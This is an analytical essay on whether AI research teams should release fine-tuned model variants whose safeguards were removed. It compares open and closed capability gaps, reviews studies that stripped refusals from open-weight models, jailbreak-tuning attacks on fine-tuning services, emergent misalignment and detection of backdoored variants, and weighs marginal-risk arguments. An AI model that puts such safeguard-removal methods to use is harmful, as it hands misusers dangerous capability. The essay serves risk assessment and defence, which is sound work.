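Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months overall. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score and the day the open model's weights became public. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

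The 93 days are the time since closed models passed Kimi's level. They don't predict when an open model will catch up with Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index with a score of 368. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. A research team inside a provider could therefore have a longer lead than the public figures show.

In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI, October 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, has a general index that combines many tests into one score, and a second version for cybersecurity. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind the estimate. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed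 models had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests, and the comparison was made before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Other measurements of the gap between open-weight models and the frontier vary. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, and Epoch AI has measured the general gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a narrower test, in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

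| Measured by | Ability | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

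These comparisons all use the best closed models, but the closed models that ordinary customers can fine-tune are weaker. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest model that Google lets them fine-tune, scored 157 on Epoch's general index, nine points below Claude Fable 5.1. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the index that Raschka used. The two indexes differ, but Kimi is probably more capable than Gemini 3.8 Flash. An outsider who can run Kimi would therefore have little reason to fine-tune Gemini on a harmful dataset.

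### Gaps in a single ability

A model's average performance across many tests can be a very poor guide to its performance on one of them. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure when Moonshot released its weights. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It scored 32.2 per cent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Anyone who judged Kimi K3 as a hacking tool by the three-month figure would have overrated it.

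For GLM-5.2, by contrast, the gap with closed models in overall ability overstates the gap in hacking by two months. CAISI judged that the model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, but matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. Developers choose what to train for, so two open models with similar averages can have very different strengths.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. One plausible explanation is that developers can train towards a public test or accidentally include its questions in the training data. For a dangerous ability with no public test, the lag may be closer to the private figure,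 in which case the headline figures overstate how well open models substitute for closed ones.

The evidence is thinner for biology. According to The Next Web, SaferAI's evaluation found GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but none of the measurements in the table covers biology separately. A team with a variant that is dangerous in biology would have to run its own comparison.

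A substitute also only has to be good enough for the outsider's task. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, which was then six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, to write working exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each cost roughly $1,000. Someone planning such an attack would gain little from a higher-scoring closed variant, which matters most for tasks that open models still fail.

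### Open models without safeguards

Two studies from 2025 measured what open-weight models could do with their safeguards removed. Both are now dated and are useful mainly for their methods.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how they made the attack versions of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI chose not to release. They stopped the model from refusing and also used reinforcement learning to make it better at dangerous tasks. One version learned to work on biological threats with a web browser, and another learned to solve hacking challenges. They then compared both versions with open and closed models on the same evaluations.

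Neither version did as well as o3, a closed model OpenAI had released 111 days before gpt-oss. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its risk framework at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have raised biological capability slightly, but did not advance it substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

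The study is a good model for estimating functional re-derivability because it went beyond removing refusals, as a determined outsider would. Testing only the released model would have missed whatever the extra training added. But OpenAI's researchers had more skill and computing power than most outsiders, so their result is closer to an upper limit than to a typical case. Whether other open models are the right comparison is disputed.

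Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, asked a narrower question: how much dangerous ability do safeguards hide? They define the safety gap as

safety gap = dangerous ability without safeguards − dangerous ability with safeguards

and published software for measuring it. Their case study covered two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards in different ways, then measured each model's biochemical and hacking ability, how often it refused, and whether its writing had suffered.

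The gap widened as the models got larger. A simple example shows why it might. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 30 of 100 dangerous questions and a large one knows 80, and that both refuse nine times out of ten. With safeguards, they answer about 3 and 8 questions correctly, so they look almost equally harmless. Without safeguards, they answer 30 and 80. The gap is 27 for the small model and 72 for the large one, although the safeguards were equally strict. (These figures are invented.)

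The capability levels in both studies are out of date. Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 date from 2024, and gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters, compared with nearly 3 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's finding that its worst-case versions fell short of o3 is therefore no reassurance about the open models of December 2026. The relation between size and the safety gap is more likely to still hold, since it doesn't depend on how good any particular model was.

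### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also try to make an open model a poor substitute by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. If the model never learned the material, an outsider has to train the model on it, which takes more data and expertise than removing safeguards.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models substantially resisted retraining on such text, even after 10,000 updates and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They could still use the information when it was supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, but in its worst-case study the model could use a browser to look up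 some of what it lacked.

Moonshot applied the idea to hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's in-house test of whether a model can exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

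The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, and is still a much better hacking tool.

One reason may be that Moonshot started from a finished model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the cuts probably didn't affect what Kimi K3 had already learned. Moonshot removed the material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, relaying a Reuters report. Hacking is also hard to separate from programming. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and a model that works with software that well can presumably find some of its flaws. Knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen seems easier to isolate,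 so the small effect on hacking is weak evidence about biology.

DeepSeek's rival open model scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test, so an outsider who wanted the best downloadable model for hacking could have chosen DeepSeek's. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, and by this test it succeeded, but it could not reduce the capabilities that were already available. Functional re-derivability depends only on the most dangerous open model, so removing data limits substitution only if every developer of a comparable open model does it.

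### What a six-month lead buys

Suppose a provider's research team finishes a variant with a dangerous capability on 1 January 2027, and the first open-weight model with the same capability appears on 1 July, giving the variant a six-month lead. If the team restricts access to the variant, people who can switch to the open model wait at most about six months, plus the short time they need to remove the open model's safeguards.

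It buys less if the team would not have shared the variant immediately. Let *L* be the lead in months, and *w* the number of months before the team would otherwise have shared it. Then

delay = max(0, *L* − *w*)

A team that planned to share the variant on 1 May gains only two months by restricting it, and one that planned to share it in August gains none.

Other routes can shorten the delay further. If the provider opened the variant's base model to fine-tuning after 11 weeks, as Google did with Gemini 3.8 Flash, an outsider who got a harmful dataset past the provider's checks would have an exact remake of the variant in March, more than three months before the open model arrived.

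In January, the team doesn't know the July date. It can only forecast from past gaps, and it has to choose the relevant one. For a hacking variant, Raschka's 93 days would suggest a delay about half as long as Epoch's six to seven months. Open developers can also change their timing. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 12 days after launching the model in its own apps. People can thus know what an open model can do some time before outsiders can retrain it.

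The six months also apply only to people who can run the substitute. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter it would need about 1.5 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent servers, and those who can't would have to wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from up to a year earlier. If that still holds, restricting the variant could keep its abilities from someone with only a home computer for up to a year.

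An old closed base model may no longer be ahead of open-weight models. Even with the longest gap measured here, ten months, open models would have reached the general level of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, by February 2026. Restricting a GPT-4.1 variant that merely lacks safeguards therefore barely delays people who can switch to an open model. The exception is a variant whose training data taught it a dangerous skill that the base model lacked. An outsider could use that data to teach an open-weight model the same skill, so the team needs to protect the data.

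## The case for and against deciding access by re-derivability

If outsiders can get something as useful as a dangerous variant anyway, withholding the variant seems to prevent little harm, and it would stop other researchers from checking the team's results or building on them. A team that accepts this argument will release whatever it judges to be re-derivable.

Restricting access hinders research. The detector built by Bao and colleagues, for instance, needs examples of backdoored variants, which someone has to supply. Safeguards also rule out some studies. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) mention a project that used models without safety filters because it simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech.

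The claim that withholding a variant prevents hardly any harm is the weaker part of the argument. The published attacks its supporters can cite show what experts can do, but most people who would misuse a variant are not experts.

### Counterfactual possession

Shevlane and Dafoe describe three ways an attacker might gain knowledge that a research team withholds. The attacker might discover it independently, get it from another attacker, or read it when another group publishes it. For a variant, the equivalents are training one, obtaining someone else's, or waiting for another team to release one.

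They would exclude the third way from the decision. They think a researcher who expects others to publish should ask what the whole field ought to decide. They give the same answer to the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature.

An attacker also has to be able to use the knowledge, not just possess it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of ready-made exploit code, which people with very little skill can run. Similarly, anyone who can type a question can use a working variant, whereas following a recipe requires an account, some money and enough skill to tell whether the training worked. A team could therefore be right that its recipe adds little for experts and still do a lot of harm by giving everyone access to the variant.

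Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same test to defenders, which weakens the case for release. If criminals can easily remake a variant, other researchers, who are usually more skilled, probably can too, and withholding it only means they must spend time and pay a training fee. The team should make the same assumption about how easy remaking is when it estimates both the harm and the benefit. One good reply is that honest researchers obey a provider's terms of use and criminals don't, so criminals may find a variant easier to get.

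### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing alternatives allow. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it in open-weight models, and the steps also work for a variant. The last column shows what a team with a hacking variant would have to find out.

| Step | For a hacking variant |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would use it, for which attacks, and with what resources |
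| Existing risk | How often such people already succeed with other tools |
| Existing defences | How well software updates and monitoring stop them |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Whether they do better with the variant than with the best model they can download |
| Ease of new defences | Whether defenders could use the variant to find and fix the same flaws first |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | How soon an equally good open model will appear, for example |

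A published attack on a fine-tuning service provides evidence for the fourth step and almost none for the others. Incomplete assessments are common. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against the six steps and found gaps in six of the studies. The gaps didn't make those six studies wrong, but the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

In their own preliminary assessments, the answer depended heavily on the kind of harm. They judged that open models added little risk when used to search automatically for software flaws, but considerable risk when used to make fake intimate images of real people. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and can't be relied on for current models, because Epoch AI has now used an open-weight model to write working Firefox exploits.

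Kapoor and colleagues also warn that the six steps don't settle whether to release a model. The steps provide no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits or to account for the downsides of not releasing it, and they miss risks nobody has thought of. A team that knew the marginal risk exactly would still have to decide how much of it to accept.

### How many misusers a release adds

Suppose *N* people would misuse a variant if it were public, and a share *r* of them would get an equivalent anyway. Releasing the variant then adds

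*N*(1 − *r*)

misusers, and it gives the rest access earlier than they would otherwise have had it. If *N* is 100, release adds 95 misusers when *r* is 0.05 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. (All the numbers in this example and the ones below are invented.)

A successful attack by experts shows that *r* is above zero, provided that at least one of the *N* people is as capable as those experts. But the case for release depends on *r* being close to one, and how close depends on the stakes and on *N*. For example, if a team would accept at most five additional misusers for the sake of research, *r* must be at least 0.95 when *N* is 100 and 0.995 when *N* is 1,000.

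Because *r* is an average over everyone who would misuse the variant, it depends on who those people are. Shevlane and Dafoe make this point about propaganda, arguing that governments may be able to build their own text generators, but a researcher should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort the people who might misuse an open model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can rework a whole model, and well-resourced actors have means comparable to a model developer's. The next table divides 100 misusers among these groups, with the last two combined.

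| Group | People | Get an equivalent by their own work | Get one if somebody passes it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Skilled developers | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Professional teams and well-resourced actors | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 91 |

If everyone has to do the work alone, *r* is 0.27 and release adds 73 misusers. A published attack is evidence about the bottom group, whose 10 members hardly affect the total. If one professional team removes an open model's safeguards and passes the result on, *r* rises to 0.91 and release adds only nine. Tse and colleagues regard this interaction between the groups as more important than the ability of any one group. The best evidence for a high *r* is therefore an equivalent model that is already in circulation and that ordinary people can run. The second condition is demanding. Tse and colleagues themselves expect misuse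 of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power. (Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in open-weight models.)

Earlier access can matter more than the additional misusers. Let *L* again be the variant's lead in months and *H* the number of months over which the team counts harm, with *H* longer than *L*. Release then adds

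*N*(1 − *r*)*H* + *NrL*

months of misuse, counting each person separately. With *N* at 100, *r* at 0.9, *H* at 24 and *L* at 6, the first term is 240 and the second is 540. More than two-thirds of the added misuse comes from people who would have got an equivalent anyway. If the equivalent already exists, *L* is zero and only the 240 months remain. A team with a high *r* and a long lead therefore has good reason to wait.

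Nobody can measure *r* precisely, so a team also has to decide how to treat the uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers could test whether the upper end of an estimated range of risk, not just the average, stays below their limit. For a variant, this means using the lowest plausible *r*. A team whose best estimate is 0.9, but which can't rule out 0.6, should plan for 40 additional misusers, not 10.

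The formula also implies that re-derivability matters mainly for releases to the general public. If the team gives access only to ten auditors it has vetted, *N* counts only the misusers among those ten and anyone they leak the variant to. *N* is then probably close to zero, so the team can share the variant with them even if no outsider could remake it. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that the relevant question is often how to release a model rather than whether to release it.

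### People who could remake a variant but wouldn't

It is easy to overestimate *r* by counting everyone who could get an equivalent instead of only those who would. If 90 of the 100 could get one but only half of those 90 would take the trouble, *r* is 0.45 and release adds 55 misusers rather than 10.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine similar reasoning in AI companies' safety policies. At least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had policies that referred in some way to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. Such a policy can allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for this not to increase misuse.

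The first obstacle is that misusers have to know that the other model exists and can help them. They may instead try a famous model that is less capable. A research team that announces a dangerous variant removes this obstacle, so its announcement might even increase *N*.

The second is ease of switching. Williams and colleagues think switching is usually easy but may be hard when someone moves from a closed model to an open one. An outsider has to make that move to replace a hosted variant with Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented servers.

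The third condition, which they consider unlikely to hold, is that the two models are no more useful together than separately. One model might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code. In that case, the release helps even people who already have an equivalent model, and *N*(1 − *r*) understates the harm.

Williams and colleagues reach these judgements by reasoning, without measuring how misusers behave. Fake intimate images offer some evidence about that behaviour. People could make them with Photoshop long before generative AI, so AI image models added nothing to what was possible. Yet Kapoor and colleagues report that people have used open models to make vast numbers of these images, partly because a fine-tuned model makes the task much easier for non-experts. No one ran a controlled comparison, and other things changed in those years too, but the example strongly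 suggests that effort deters some people.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about websites that host open models. Removing a dangerous model from such a site is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, although motivated people can still find a copy elsewhere. An outsider who uses a provider's fine-tuning service also risks being detected and losing their account. That risk will deter some people, but how many is unknown.

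Defenders of release can reply that people who give up so easily are rarely capable of the worst crimes. This is plausible for biological weapons, which require laboratory work that no model can do for a novice, but much less so for harassment, fraud or fake images, where a casual user can do serious harm in an afternoon. A team should therefore estimate *r* separately for each kind of misuse.

### Tunable closed models compared with open ones

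Some researchers argue that a closed model that customers can fine-tune is hardly safer than an open one. Stanford HAI concluded in 2024 that fine-tunable closed models are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile". It advised policymakers to focus more on how people use models and less on whether they are open or closed.

Murphy and colleagues went further in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, arguing that until developers find safeguards that resist tampering, companies and policymakers should treat the release of any tunable model as the release of its "evil twin", equally capable and usable for any malicious purpose. If they are right, the provider created the danger when it opened its fine-tuning service, and a research team that shares one more variant adds little to that danger.

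The opposing view is that a provider can monitor a hosted variant and withdraw it. Raman and colleagues point out that a provider can make a closed model unavailable very quickly. The provider can also fix a flaw for all users at once, while the developer of an open model can't make anyone install an update. Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious. They write that closed developers can restrict or block access "in theory", and warn against assuming a closed release is safer without checking how well its safeguards work.

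The published attacks support the first side, and Stanford HAI found that attacking GPT-3.5 Turbo was as easy and cheap as attacking an open model. But these experiments tested how easily someone can make a dangerous variant, not how long they could keep using it. Ordinary customers also can't fine-tune the strongest public models, so they can't make dangerous variants of them this way.

The other side can point to providers' ability to switch off the variants they host. On 14 January 2027 OpenAI will switch off every ordinary GPT-4.1 variant on its service, which Meta could never do with downloaded copies of Llama 2. However, switching off all variants on a published date is much easier than finding the one dangerous variant among thousands of harmless ones. Providers have not published how often they succeed in finding dangerous variants.

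The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly providers detect dangerous variants, and neither side has that figure. Suppose 100 people each obtain a dangerous variant and want to use it for a year. With open weights, they get 1,200 months of use between them. If the variants are hosted and the provider finds and shuts down 20 per cent of the remaining ones at the end of each month, they get about 466 months. If it finds only 2 per cent a month, they get about 1,076. A tunable closed model is clearly safer than an open one at the higher detection rate, but at the lower rate Stanford HAI's conclusion is about right.

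A high detection rate is a reason for a team to give people access to the hosted variant rather than a recipe they could use on an open model. A low rate makes the hosted variant nearly as dangerous as downloadable weights, at least until the provider retires the base model.

### Small risks that add up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the total risk may rise substantially over a series of releases even if the marginal risk from each release appears acceptable. For example, if each of 20 releases increases the total risk by 5 per cent, the risk ends up at about 2.7 times its original level (1.05²⁰).

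*marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, points out that if ten AI companies each increase the risk by 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent. It adds that a company can stay below any limit on the risk added by a single step if it takes smaller steps more often. A research team could do the same by releasing a series of variants, each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

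The strength of this objection depends on whether the releases overlap. If ten teams release equivalent variants, the first may add 73 misusers, but the others add very few because the same people already have what they want. The post makes a similar concession in a footnote, which says that adding the risks of two systems overstates the total when either one would have been enough to cause the harm. The danger is greater when each variant can do a little more than the one before, because every team compares its variant with the latest release and finds a small difference, while the abilities available to everyone keep growing.

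The obvious remedy is to limit the total risk as well as the risk added at each step. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A single research team can't limit the total because it doesn't know what other teams are about to release. It could at least add up the risk from its own releases, and a provider or government body could track the total across teams.

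### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline against which a release is compared. Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but they reject this as the only test. Many models with poor safeguards are already in circulation, so almost anything looks acceptable beside them. They argue that as the number of models grows, this comparison could lead to exponential growth in risk, and they call relying on it for open-weight releases "a slippery slope".

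AI companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a fixed baseline. It uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate how likely a harmful scenario is without language models, then estimates how much the models add.

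Other industries compare new products with existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a principle from European transport regulation that a new system may not introduce more risk than the current state of the art. This works well for trains because each generation is usually at least as safe as the last, so the standard tightens over time. With AI models, the most dangerous system available tends to become more capable each year, so the same principle permits increasing risk.

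Suppose that 5 of 100 would-be attackers could succeed without AI, 80 could with today's models, and 90 could if a team released its variant. The release would add 10 to the number who could succeed today, and would bring the total increase from AI to 85.

A defender of re-derivability can reasonably reply that the team can't recall the models that already help 75 people, so withholding the variant will prevent at most 10 successful attacks, whatever the baseline. The moving baseline is therefore the right one for deciding whether to release the variant. The fixed baseline is useful for judging whether the total is tolerable. A total of 80 may be a reason for governments and developers to act even if the team's release would hardly change it. A team should report both figures, since the smaller one alone could make a bad situation look safe.

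### Counting other people's releases

The estimate of *r* becomes unreliable when it includes releases that other teams have not yet made. Suppose three teams have equivalent variants, and each expects the other two to release theirs. Each concludes that *r* is one and that its own release will give access to nobody new. All three release, and 100 people get a dangerous variant that none would have had if the teams had held back. This is why Shevlane and Dafoe exclude future publication by others from the decision.

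A comment under the LessWrong post gives a more extreme example. Three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and whichever builds it first has a 90 per cent chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of disaster is 89.28 per cent with three developers and 86.4 per cent with two. Each developer can truthfully claim to add less than three percentage points, and these three additions sum to less than a tenth of the total risk.

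The law has dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who developed cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause it. Each company could say that he would have fallen ill even if it had protected him, because the others didn't. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

The LessWrong post uses a less suitable comparison, a laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second, equally careless laboratory would not make this acceptable, but considering marginal risk leads to the same conclusion. If the accidents are independent, two laboratories have a 1.99 per cent monthly chance of starting a pandemic, so the second nearly doubles the risk. The asbestos case is more relevant to re-derivability because one mine's contribution may make no difference to the outcome.

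Competition can make the problem worse. Williams and colleagues worry that the least responsible company will set the standard for the others. OpenAI's 2025 policy is meant to prevent this. The company may lower its safeguards in response to a competitor's release only if it has rigorously confirmed the release, judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announces the change, and stays more protective than the competitor. A research team could adopt a similar rule and count only equivalents that it has confirmed exist.

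Ignoring every future release would go too far, though. If an open-weight developer has announced that it will publish an equivalent model next month, a team that withholds its variant delays access by a month at most, whatever it thinks the field should do. The case is less clear when a release is only forecast, because open-weight developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot have shown they will sometimes delay or weaken a model for safety. Treating such releases as inevitable may also help bring them about.

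### Counting the team's own publications

A team can also raise *r* by publishing its recipe. Suppose that *r* is 0.2 for a new variant, so releasing it would add 80 misusers. The team publishes the recipe first, which raises *r* to 0.8 and adds 60 misusers. It then releases the variant on the grounds that most misusers could make it anyway, which adds another 20. Together, the two steps add the same 80 misusers as an immediate release.

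The master's students who replicated GPT-2 did something similar. Once they published their version, nobody else needed to build one, so they helped create the situation they meant to reveal.

A team can avoid this error by estimating *r* once, before it publishes anything, and treating the paper, the data and the variant as parts of one release. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend more broadly that researchers judge a paper by the family of methods that will develop from it, because later work often fixes the weaknesses of a first version. A recipe that produces a clumsy variant today may produce a much better one when applied to next year's open-weight model.

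A later team that had no part in publishing the recipe, however, can properly count everyone who would use it, because the recipe is public whatever that team does. The team still has to estimate how many people that is, since a public recipe is useless to anyone who can't get a suitable model to train or doesn't know how to train one.

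## What researchers share and what they hold back

A team with a dangerous model variant has up to five things it could release. Outsiders might be able to obtain equivalents of some of these without the team's help, but not others, so the team has to judge each one separately. It also has to consider which ones it could withdraw if it judged wrong.

### What a team can release

A research team can report the finding that training removed a model's safeguards, usually with the model's name and the share of harmful requests it then answered. The team can also release the training data, which is the file of examples, or the full recipe, which adds the settings and whatever the team learned from failed attempts. It can let other people use the hosted variant through its account. If it started from an open-weight model, it can publish the variant's weights.

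| Item | Who can withdraw it later | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Nobody | They know that an attack on this model can work |
| Training data | Nobody, once people have copies | They skip the work of finding or writing examples |
| Full recipe | Nobody, though a provider can stop it working on its own service | They need much less skill and fewer attempts |
| Use of a hosted variant | The team or the provider | They get answers without training anything |
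| Weights (open models only) | Nobody, once people have copies | They have the variant and can train it further |

Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider starting with nothing would need 200 hours to assemble working data, 50 to find suitable settings, and 10 to open an account and run the job. Sharing only the finding might save a few of these 260 hours, although it might also persuade more people to try. Sharing the data would leave 60 hours of work, and sharing the full recipe, including the settings, would leave 10. The data would also save work for an outsider who started from an open-weight model.

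People can keep the answers they have saved even after a team withdraws a hosted variant. A report from the defence think tank RUSI warns that someone who queries a model systematically can use the answers to train an imitation (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). A team that shares a hosted variant should therefore limit how many questions each person can ask.

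Researchers can't recall a file after sharing it, even if they gave it only to approved people. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The same could happen to a training file or a recipe.

### What research teams have decided

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published its finding but restricted use of the variants. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an interim report on the work behind *Jailbreak-Tuning*, offered a demonstration of the variants to people who requested one for research, journalism or other professional purposes. It also included a dangerous answer from GPT-4o, with several parts cut and details such as exact ingredients hidden.

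FAR.AI's newsletter *AI Safety* (2025) describes the demonstration as an educational tool that lets "qualified researchers" see for themselves how fine-tuning attacks defeat safeguards. It doesn't explain why FAR.AI limited access. Murphy and colleagues warn that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, but FAR.AI can withdraw a demonstration that runs on its own systems.

Restricting access makes sense because it keeps the demonstration from people who couldn't make a variant themselves, while a journalist or researcher with a good reason to see it only has to ask. Re-derivability alone would have been a reason to open the demonstration to everyone, because FAR.AI's main claim was that the safeguards on these models are easy to remove.

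Jan Betley and colleagues released the training data from their 2025 study of emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on mildly harmful examples from one subject makes a model behave badly on many others. Other researchers could not download the team's GPT-4o variants, because OpenAI kept the weights, but they could use the data. Egler and colleagues used datasets from the 2025 study to train three of the 13 variants in their auditing test, two as attacks and one as a harmless comparison.

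The original team had supplied the data, so that was not re-derivation, but it shows how much a data release can change. The data will also outlast the original variants, since anyone can try it on another model. This risk is probably acceptable for data that makes a model behave worse without teaching it much, but it would be harder to accept for data that teaches a model to find software flaws.

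Teams that study defences have a strong reason to publish, since others can't compare methods without common test material. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* released its benchmark and code "to facilitate further research".

Egler and colleagues publicly released their auditing agent, with its instructions and tools, so that others could reproduce the results. They also documented how they trained the 13 variants. In their ethics statement, they say that they replicated published attacks only to evaluate the defence and revealed no new ones. They justify the release partly on the grounds that the attacks were already public, which is a modest form of the re-derivability argument.

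Publishing the agent itself carries a different risk, because attackers can study a public detector for weaknesses. A provider using the agent could reduce this risk by keeping its own instructions and alarm threshold private. Publication also lets other researchers find those weaknesses, and the agent missed too many attacks for providers to rely on it unchanged.

### Published schemes for grading access

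Four published schemes set different levels of access to similar material. None was written specifically for dangerous fine-tuned variants, but a team can borrow from all of them.

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested jailbreak prompts on eight open-weight systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives each system's overall grade, but reports results for each type of attack or harm only as averages across systems. Only authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the attack prompts and code, under controlled conditions.

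MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical harm. For each type of harm, it considered factors such as severity, whether the content has any lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. Releasing information is more dangerous when information is what attackers mainly lack.

MLCommons has different plans for two especially sensitive categories. For weapons that can kill indiscriminately, it expects to keep publishing only averages across systems. It expects to publish results for individual systems on child sexual exploitation once it can give reliable margins of error, because experts advised that these results would help organisations that respond to such abuse. The plans differ partly because of who needs the information, a factor that researchers would overlook if they considered only attackers.

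The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* comes from an industry body for AI developers and covers tests of what models can do in biology. It has three tiers:

- the public gets the research question, broad methods, main findings and limitations;
- trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, also get detailed methods and an outline of any fine-tuning that made the model more capable;
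- only parties that need to act, such as the model's developer, get specific vulnerabilities and the training data used to improve the model's performance in biology.

The scheme is stricter than MLCommons's, which lets trusted researchers examine working attacks. A dangerous result can move an item to a more private tier. Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publicly disclose fine-tuning and similar enhancements, but the group did not reach a consensus.

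Under the Forum's scheme, a team can share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months. This works well for a flaw in a single product but less well for a training file, which might still remove the safeguards of an open-weight model after a closed provider has fixed its service.

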